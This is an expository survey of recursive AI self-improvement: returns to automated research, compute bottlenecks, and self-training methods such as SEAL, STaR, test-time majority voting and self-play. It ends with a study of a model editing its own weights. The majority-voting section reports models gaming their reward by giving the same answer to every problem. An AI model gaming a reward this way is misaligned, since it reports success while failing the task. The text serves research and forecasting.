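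Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has been tripling every year, and so have the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments. This gives

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

The result depends heavily on the choice of efficiency estimate. Estimates in the collected studies range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in inputs, r would be about 0.4 using the lowest estimate and 2.1 using the highest.

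AI does not yet do all the research, so research effort may grow more slowly than efficiency. If doubling efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^φ (phi), progress accelerates by itself only when r × φ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate φ using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling effective compute has historically added about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, research effort would have to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by roughly 15% per point, to reach that threshold.

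They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as staff reported in a survey, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress probably wasn't accelerating by itself, especially as the survey figure is likely too high.

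That conclusion is fragile. The calculated gain of 9% per point is an average over 16 points, which hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each one added about 17%, which is above the threshold. If efficiency has been improving tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the calculated 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose".

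A company could also cross the threshold unnoticed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before its progress visibly speeds up. Rapid progress can also occur without self-amplification, for instance when researchers are very productive. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is therefore compatible with r × φ above or below 1.

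### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The derivation of r assumed that research effort comes only from researchers. But experiments also need chips, and a company that gains a million AI researchers overnight does not gain any chips. Probably the most important dispute about automated research is whether those researchers could manage with the chips the company already has.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A standard formula for research effort is

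R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight given to labour. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and computing power stays fixed, with equal weights:

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.3 | 30 | None |
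| σ = 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| σ = 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Amdahl's law is the special case of this formula in which σ is 0.5 and E is 1. Research effort is then 1 / ((1 − a) + a/L), where labour's weight a is Amdahl's share f and the increase in labour L is his speed-up s. The same kind of ceiling applies whenever σ is below 1, but if σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for the missing chips.

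At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but acceleration is harder. Research effort grows only as L^a, so r must exceed 1/a instead of 1. If labour and computing power have equal weights, the threshold is 2. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If companies divide their spending efficiently, labour's weight is also about a third and the threshold is about 3. Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate of r, which counts both labour and computing power as inputs, would fall far short of that. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 measures the return to cognitive work alone, so it should not be reduced again to account for labour's weight.

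Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips as the relative prices of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline version, which counts all the computing power available for research, labour and computing power are substitutes (σ above 1). In their other version, which counts how many experiments near the size of the leading models that computing power could run, the two are complements (σ below 1), and a shortage of chips would hold back even an enormous number of AI researchers.

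The two versions differ because the leading models grew along with the companies' computing power. A company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many experiments of the old size, but perhaps no more at full size. The answer depends on whether small experiments predict what works in large models. If they do, better algorithms also ease the shortage of computing power, since an experiment that needed 1,000 chips needs only 500 after efficiency doubles. This saving disappears if researchers must test their ideas on the largest models they can train.

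There is some evidence that small experiments are not enough. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found that algorithmic progress has been much faster at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme model in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

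where T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to take advantage of the better algorithms. Doubling both raises capability to 40,000. But they also suggest that companies may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have ever more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work without them.

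Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. This shows that experiments are worth paying for at current prices, but not whether researchers could manage with fewer. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing this by giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

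### Three loops and their delays

AI could eventually help with the supply of chips too. Forethought distinguishes three loops through which better AI leads to still better AI:

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Odds that the loop accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
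| Chip technology | Research at chip designers and manufacturers | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% | About 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Building and running the factories | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 10⁵ times on Earth |

The software loop is the fastest but the least likely to sustain itself. Hardware research has historically had much better returns than software research. Each doubling of its inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although the figure for cognitive work alone would be lower. Chip production could keep growing even without new ideas, since robots that build factories and more robots can double their output by doubling their own number. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 75% with software and chip technology combined and at 90% with all three loops. It describes these odds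 as very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

If computing power limits the software loop, progress might come in waves. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software efficiency rises about a thousandfold and then slows, and improvement speeds up again as better chips and more factories arrive. In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology never accelerate by themselves, and progress speeds up only once more factories are built.

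The delays also limit how fast the software loop can run. If a training run takes three months, a company can produce only four new generations a year, even if every other step becomes instant. This is Amdahl's law again, with the training run as the part that AI doesn't speed up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar result, with the length of the development cycle setting the pace once research is very fast. Companies could partly avoid this limit by updating existing models, since post-training takes much less time than pretraining.

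In another loop, already under way, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop can also run into non-technical obstacles. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### Has progress started to slow?

Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which covers 13 models. This makes it hard to argue that pretraining has reached a limit, since one would expect progress to slow if chips or new ideas were already in short supply.

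The record is much weaker evidence about r, which concerns what happens when AI supplies the extra research effort and the number of chips stays fixed. OpenAI's graph shows only the loss and the date, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same graph with training compute in place of dates.

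The steep fall in loss also has a plausible explanation that involves little AI assistance. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas all at once and then used chips that it had not been able to exploit before. The timing fits, and gw considers this the leading explanation. But a backlog eventually runs out, so this explanation will become much less convincing if the loss keeps falling as steeply through 2027.

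The measurements may exaggerate the change. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some of the early progress and make the later improvement look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

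Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a difficult task may take thousands. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss also leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

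A limit on pretraining would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when the base model's loss stayed the same, the capabilities of open-weight models rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behave similarly, which is uncertain, about half of their progress could continue even if pretraining stopped improving.

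METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked public records from seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient, including the chess program Stockfish, text compression and the training of a small language model. As of August 2026, none had clearly accelerated, although AI had contributed to records in two of them. But discoveries of mathematical results and software vulnerabilities had clearly sped up. AI companies may be making faster progress in private, but the results count against the idea that AI automatically speeds up progress on any problem with a clear numerical score.

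### Data, judgement and other missing pieces

Progress may come more from better data than from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the experiment could have missed recipes that help only at large scale. If the result holds for large models, automated researchers that excel at designing networks but cannot find or create better data would miss most of the potential gain.

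Ege Erdil and other sceptics of a rapid takeoff have argued that a shortage of good data could hold back automation. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might help ease the shortage, because it can design some of the tasks on which later models train. Filtering pretraining text, however, may give companies only a one-time boost.

AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose development needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency is

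1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When A₁ and A₂ both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI makes A₂ a hundred times better and A₁ stays the same, A rises to 0.99, so a hundredfold improvement in one process less than doubles the whole. This is called a growth spurt: progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

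AI might not improve research judgement, but the evidence Cunningham and colleagues collect is mixed. In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's ideas, though a high rating does not show that an idea works. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in taste and execution.

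In developers' own tests of models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AI generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it solved few complex debugging problems. Benchmark questions also differ from the problems that come up when training a real model, so these results don't show whether judgement will remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will become good at measurable improvements to algorithms while remaining worse at major breakthroughs. But they add that even a narrow system might discover something, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that quickly leads to broader progress.

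The sceptics and their critics agree on most of these mechanisms but disagree about how strong they are. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. The two forecasts concern different events, since an AI could build its successor without causing an intelligence explosion. The METR note considers shortages of data, computing power and experiments, as well as AI skills that are too narrow, and does not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. It concludes that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

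## Models trained on data they generate themselves

Weight self-modification changes the model that does the work, unlike automated research. The model can change its weights indirectly by supplying the data, tasks or rewards for an ordinary training algorithm. This can easily reinforce the model's own mistakes, so the result depends heavily on the method used to separate its good outputs from its bad ones.

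### SEAL: a model that writes its own training text

Training a model on a document is a surprisingly poor way to make it remember the contents. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, which teaches a model to rewrite new material in a form it can learn from. They call the model's instructions for its own training a "self-edit".

Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. One round works as follows:

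1. The model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. This list is the self-edit.
2. A short fine-tuning run trains a copy of the model on the list, using the same low-rank method (LoRA) as SIA.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the self-edit's score.
4. The system tests five self-edits for each of 50 passages, keeps the best one per passage and discards the trial copies.
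5. A second fine-tuning run trains the original model on the 50 winning self-edits, so it writes more like them in the next round.

If θ is the model's weights and SE is a self-edit, the trial update is

θ′ = FineTune(θ, SE)

and the reward depends on how well the model with weights θ′ answers the questions. Steps 4 and 5 are a simple form of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model therefore gets better at writing training text, and can use that skill on passages it has never seen.

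After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on 200 new passages with 974 questions. They either updated a fresh copy of the model for each passage or trained one copy on all 200:

| Training data | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
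| Passage and text written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Reinforcement learning raised the score from the model's self-edits by about seven points on single passages. SEAL's lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, which could easily be chance. The lead is clearer when one model has to learn all 200 passages.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. Each self-edit was a list of settings in which Llama-3.2-1B chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which altered copies of the examples to train on, such as rotated or resized grids. After reinforcement learning on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 72.5% led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement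 learning. The model solved none of the puzzles without a weight update.

These scores are weak evidence of performance on ARC as a whole, because the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings people had found. Those settings scored 100%. The experiment still shows that a small model can learn to choose sensible training settings.

SEAL takes a lot of computation because the system must train and test a model to score each self-edit. This takes 30 to 45 seconds, while checking a mathematical answer may only require comparing two strings. In each round on SQuAD, the researchers tested 250 self-edits three times each, for a total of 750 trial updates, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself with the passage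 in its context, but errors in its questions would affect the reward.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. In both SEAL and the follow-up, self-edits can specify only training data and settings. The follow-up gives the model more freedom in designing them but studies only one round of improvement.

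### Forgetting across repeated updates

Most of SEAL's results come from separate updates to fresh copies of a model. A model that kept learning would have to make each update on top of the last. The same weights store all its knowledge, so learning a new passage can disrupt the weights it uses to answer questions about earlier ones. Researchers call severe cases of this catastrophic forgetting.

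Zweiger and colleagues tested how well the model retained earlier passages by updating it on eight passages in turn and, after each update, retesting it on all the passages so far. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward measures only performance on the current passage, so it does not penalise the loss of earlier knowledge. The researchers suggest penalising updates that damage earlier skills, or restricting updates to changes that interfere less with them.

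Another option is to save all the training data and retrain from the original weights each time. This avoids applying one update on top of another, but each training run has to cover everything the model should remember. SEAL also scored lower when trained on all 200 passages together than with separate updates, probably because the passages interfered with one another.

### STaR: learning from correct solutions

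*STaR*, or the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), starts with problems that have known final answers but no worked solutions. The model writes a solution to each problem, and the system keeps those that reach the right answer. It fine-tunes the model on them, and the improved model then attempts the problems again. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original weights.

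The model trains only on solutions that match the answer key, so it learns nothing from problems it cannot solve. Zelikman and colleagues found that the model eventually stopped solving new problems. They then gave it the right answer as a hint, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and removed the hint before training. After one round with hints, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%.

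STaR raised the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on grade-school mathematics from 3.1% to only 10.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, it raised accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%. Training GPT-J to answer the same test directly, without reasoning, reached 60.0%.

STaR trains the model on any reasoning that reaches the right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. On a five-choice question, a guess is right a fifth of the time. Sampling more varied solutions made this problem worse, and in arithmetic the written steps eventually became meaningless. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often worsens calibration while improving accuracy, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a poorer guide to whether it is right.

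### Test-time training and majority voting

Test-time training updates a model's weights on the problems it is currently trying to solve. In SEAL's ARC experiment, for example, the model trained on each puzzle's example grids before answering. Problems faced at test time usually come without an answer key.

Test-time reinforcement learning uses a model's most common answer in place of an answer key. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each problem 64 times, and the system rewards the attempts that agree with the most common answer. This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

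The model trained on the same problems it was scored on, but without their answers. It was not just memorising, because it also improved on mathematics benchmarks it had not trained on. Some of the gain may have come from learning to finish within the limit of 3,072 tokens. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on the easiest MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

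### How a vote can reinforce a shared error

Suppose a coat costs $80, and a shop cuts the price by 25% and then raises it by 25%. The right answer is $75, but it is tempting to assume that the changes cancel out. Out of ten attempts, the model answers $80 five times, $75 three times and something else twice. The vote picks $80, so training rewards the five attempts that made the mistake and discourages the three that were right. If each round of training doubles the odds of the majority answer, the error soon takes over:

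| Round | $80 (wrong) | $75 (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% |

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a general version of this result, in which the probability of the model's most common answer approaches 100% whether or not that answer is correct.

Collecting more votes makes things worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with two possible answers. If ρ is the model's chance of answering correctly, then the chance that a vote of m attempts disagrees with the model's true favourite is at most

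e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, so a large vote reliably finds the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the model is right 40% of the time, a single attempt is wrong 60% of the time, a vote of 11 is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues' method can make training more cautious when the vote is close, but it cannot detect a wrong majority without outside information, because a large wrong majority looks the same as a large right one. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) similarly rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong.

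Yet majority voting worked for Zuo and colleagues even though the vote was right on only 37% of the AIME problems at the start. They attribute this to the model's wrong answers being scattered. If two attempts at the coat problem give $80, one gives $75 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the vote still wrongly picks $80, but those seven attempts correctly receive no reward. Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards were correct. That is only a modest improvement on giving every attempt zero, which would have been correct for roughly 87% of attempts because the model was initially right about 13% of the time.

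*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Training combines the updates from many problems, and at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if they push the weights in unrelated directions. A hundred unrelated pushes of equal size add up to only about ten times the size of one, compared with a hundred times if they all go in the same direction.

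In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them. In the coat example, the model might learn from other problems to work out percentages step by step, which would correct the mistake. But if the model treats percentage changes as cancelling out in every problem, the errors reinforce one another. Wilson and colleagues tested this difference by flipping some of the true rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share according to a common rule ruined it.

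A model can also get a perfect reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the majority vote among its own answers. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the true answers. After 400 to 600 training steps, its accuracy on new problems began to collapse while its reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case in which a model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward for both.

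Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. This still requires some outside checking, but much less than labelling every problem would.

### Self-play

In self-play, a model creates its own opponents or problems. In a game, it plays against copies of itself, and the rules determine who won. In programming or mathematics, one copy can write problems for another to solve, and a program checks the solutions. The training signal comes from the rules or the checker, so a mistake that both copies share doesn't automatically count as correct.

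Chen and colleagues describe several systems that train on data they generate themselves. R-Zero starts with one model and no human-written problems. It trains a Challenger to write problems that a Solver can only just solve, and the two improve together. Agent0 does the same with tasks that require tools. Self-play has also worked well in formal theorem proving, where a proof checker can reject every invalid proof.

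Even with a reliable checker, the Challenger may keep producing a narrow type of problem that earns a high reward but leaves the Solver with little to learn. One study in the survey found that self-play collapses unless researchers control both which problems enter the training data and how closely the reward reflects reality. A system without a checker has to rely on a vote or on another model's judgement.

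### How many rounds the gains lasted

A "round" can mean anything from one small weight update to a complete retraining, so the counts below are not directly comparable:

| System | Amount of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STaR, arithmetic | 16 rounds of retraining | 89.5% accuracy |
| STaR, grade-school mathematics | 36 rounds, then 10 with hints | 10.7% accuracy |
| SEAL, SQuAD | 2 rounds of 50 passages | 47.0%, with diminishing returns after that |
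| TTRL, AIME 2024 | 80 training episodes | 40.2% accuracy |
| Majority voting, 17,000 problems | 400 to 600 small updates | Peak, followed by collapse |

According to Chen and colleagues, on-policy self-distillation did not exist before 2026, and dozens of papers already study it. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives extra information, such as a reference solution. The other copy, the student, receives only the problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. This resembles STaR's hints but gives feedback on every token, not just on whether the final answer was right. It often fails with models that reason at length, because the teacher already has the solution and writes shorter, more direct text. The student may copy that style without learning how to find the solution.

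Other methods would let a model keep learning while people use it. Some turn the reasoning from past problems into small, lasting memories. Others add a periodic "sleep" phase, in which training transfers recent experience into the weights. These methods could avoid the long wait for a successor model, but they would have to solve the forgetting problem that SEAL exposed.

Even reliable rewards may not keep a long series of updates stable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's success at programming rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though its code was scored with real tests. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier state did not prevent the collapse. Other research has found that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs gradually lose the rarer kinds of text. Adding outside data or feedback can prevent this decline, but nobody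 knows how much is needed.

### Is self-play self-improvement or only a source of data?

*Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* does not count self-play as self-improvement because it is "just a way to generate data". An AI that analysed its losses, found a weakness and tested a remedy would be improving itself, but in ordinary self-play the training algorithm makes the improvements. In their history of the field, Ren and colleagues similarly describe Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as an advanced learning system rather than a fully self-improving one, because its learning algorithm never changed.

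The argument for calling self-play self-improvement is that a player that gets stronger also gives itself a stronger opponent, so it can learn more from its next games. A fixed program that generates arithmetic problems provides no such feedback. One commenter on the post cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and improved a great deal before levelling off. The commenter argues that reaching superhuman ability this way is what people expect from recursive self-improvement and from little else.

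The feedback argument is convincing because each improvement helps to produce the next. But self-play does not meet the strict definition from Pu and colleagues, which requires a system to revise its own method of improvement. SEAL comes closer because it improves the model's ability to write training data, but the researchers' reinforcement learning procedure stays fixed. AlphaGo Zero's training procedure was also fixed, yet it surpassed the best human players. A more serious obstacle to repeating its success elsewhere is that few real tasks have rules for scoring millions of attempts as reliably, and with as little computation, as the rules of Go.

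## Models that edit their own weights directly

In SEAL and similar methods, a model supplies training data, but an ordinary training algorithm calculates the new weights. A model can also skip the algorithm and write new values directly into its weights. This is easy to do, since weights are numbers in a file, but it is hard to know which of several billion numbers to change, because no programmer chose them and hardly any mean anything on their own.

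Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, report what they believe is the first case of a language model improving itself by editing its own weights directly. They used Qwen3.5, a family of open models, and their main results come from the version with 27 billion weights (27B).

### What the model could see and do

The task was competition mathematics. At the start of each session, the model answered 256 practice problems and received its graded answers. In each turn after that, it could either run Python code or request a "forward pass". In this experiment, a forward pass is a batch of work in which the model answers up to several hundred practice questions or records its internal activity on up to 256 texts. Each session allowed 200 code runs and 20 forward passes.

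In the Python session, the model could read and replace weights, but it could not use gradients or optimisers, which training uses to calculate how to adjust each weight. It also could not change a few components, such as the output layer, and the instructions prohibited edits that just made the model stop thinking early. The model edited a copy of its weights and kept running on the originals, so a bad edit could not impair its ability to edit.

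### Hidden states and the edit

For every token, each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called the token's hidden state, to the next layer. Each layer uses the hidden state it receives to calculate an update, then adds that update to the hidden state. The layer's output matrices determine what it adds. You can think of a hidden state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each update as moving that point in some direction.

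In one session, the 27B model compared the hidden states of 20 answers that had finished with those of 20 that had run out of tokens. It averaged each group and took the difference, which gave a direction *u* pointing from "finished" towards "unfinished". It then weakened a layer's push in that direction with the edit

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Here W is an output matrix, *u* has length 1, and uᵀW measures how much of the layer's output points along *u*. The edit subtracts α times that part and doesn't change anything at right angles to *u*. Suppose a layer adds (3, 4) to a two-dimensional hidden state, and *u* points along the first dimension. If α is 0.05, the edited layer adds (2.85, 4). If α is 1, it adds (0, 4), and if α is 5, it adds (−12, 4), a strong push in the opposite direction along *u*.

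The model first tried this on layers 56 and 48 of its 64, where the two groups differed most. Its tests showed that those edits were mostly harmful, so it moved to layer 8 and removed 5% of the direction there.

### Testing the edited weights against the original

To judge an edit, the model ran a paired test, in which the edited and unedited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem *i*, let dᵢ be the share of correct answers with the edit minus the share without it. If the original gets four answers out of eight right and the edited version gets five, dᵢ is 0.125. The estimated effect over *m* problems is the average:

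effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m) / m

Pairing removes much of the noise caused by some problems being harder than others. Some noise remains because the same weights and seed can produce slightly different answers on a second run. A few changed answers therefore don't prove a real difference, and the test also reports a standard error.

The layer 8 edit did better than the original in all three of its paired tests. On 490 problems that no session had seen, with eight answers per problem, it raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%, an increase that was only just statistically significant.

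Fan and colleagues then added a check. Before the model could submit an edit, the framework tested it on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model decided whether to submit or withdraw it. They report the first eight sessions run this way:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 57.8% |
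| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in the last layer | 6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | Withdrawn |
| 5 and 6 | Decay rate changed in 1 layer and in 9 layers | 0.2 each | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 | 63.8% |

The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are far too large to be due to chance. The 95% interval for session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points.

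The best edit, made in session 8, added the same number to the time-step bias in every linear-attention layer. It did not use a hidden-state direction. Linear-attention layers keep a running summary of the text so far, in which older material gradually fades, and the time-step bias helps set how fast it fades. By the model's account, faster fading keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. A person or a simple script could have found this edit by trying a handful of values, so a useful control would be a program that tries simple edits at random with the same number of tests.

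The check was good at rejecting useless edits but poor at ranking the rest. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on the reserved problems, but gained 0.5 and 6.6 points respectively on the unseen ones. A system that kept only the edit that did best in the check would have chosen session 2 over the edit that gained the most on the unseen problems.

### Better reasoning, or more finished answers?

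An answer counted as wrong if the model was still thinking when it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. About a third of the original model's answers failed in this way, and both successful edits reduced the number. The last column below divides the share of correct answers by the share that finished:

| Weights | Ran out of tokens | Correct | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86% |
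| Session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edited models ran out of tokens less often, and their finished answers were correct about as often as before. Finishing more answers could therefore account for nearly all of the gain. If the additional finished answers were to harder problems, as they may have been, the models must also have reasoned somewhat better to keep the rate at 86%, but there is no direct evidence of this.

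Most of the unfinished answers were simply too long, but some were stuck in loops. In one, the original model wrote the same sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so stopping every loop could not explain the whole 7.5-point drop in unfinished answers.

A higher token limit might recover much of the same accuracy, but long answers would use more computing power. The edit is useful either way because it lets the model solve more problems within a given token limit. Testing both versions at several limits would show how much of the gain remains when the model has plenty of tokens to finish.

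### Repairing a damaged copy

When a model fails to improve its own weights, it may be bad at editing them, or no simple fix may exist. To tell which, Fan and colleagues created a fault with a known cause. They overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random values that had 200 times the matrix's normal spread. The damaged copy solved none of 200 unseen problems. They told the undamaged 27B model only that some values in the copy were corrupt.

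The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers, but its tests disproved this. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in layer 30 and no higher than about 162 in any other matrix. The model wrongly diagnosed the damage as widespread, so it capped the weights at 15 times the median in 19 undamaged matrices as well as the one in layer 30. The copy then solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers capped only the matrix in layer 30, the copy solved 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes had lowered the score by 22 percentage points.

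The repair also worked on tasks the model had not tested it on. On six image benchmarks, the copy's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. The model could have opened files that held the original weights, but the researchers checked all the code it ran and found that it had not. The repaired values also did not resemble the originals.

This is good evidence that the model can search for a fault, test its guesses and recover from a wrong one. It is weaker evidence that the model understands its own workings, because random values this large stand out in a simple statistic, and the model could cap them without knowing what layer 30 does. Weaker noise, 20 or 60 times the normal spread, left the copy about as accurate as before, so the experiment could test only severe damage.

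### Smaller models

The 2B, 4B and 9B versions all failed. The 2B model never made an edit. Nine in ten of its code runs crashed, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model ran 17 paired tests of its edits, and the edited weights solved no problems in any of them. It kept adding changes, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9B model mostly added random noise to its weights, tested it only on problems it already got wrong, and submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

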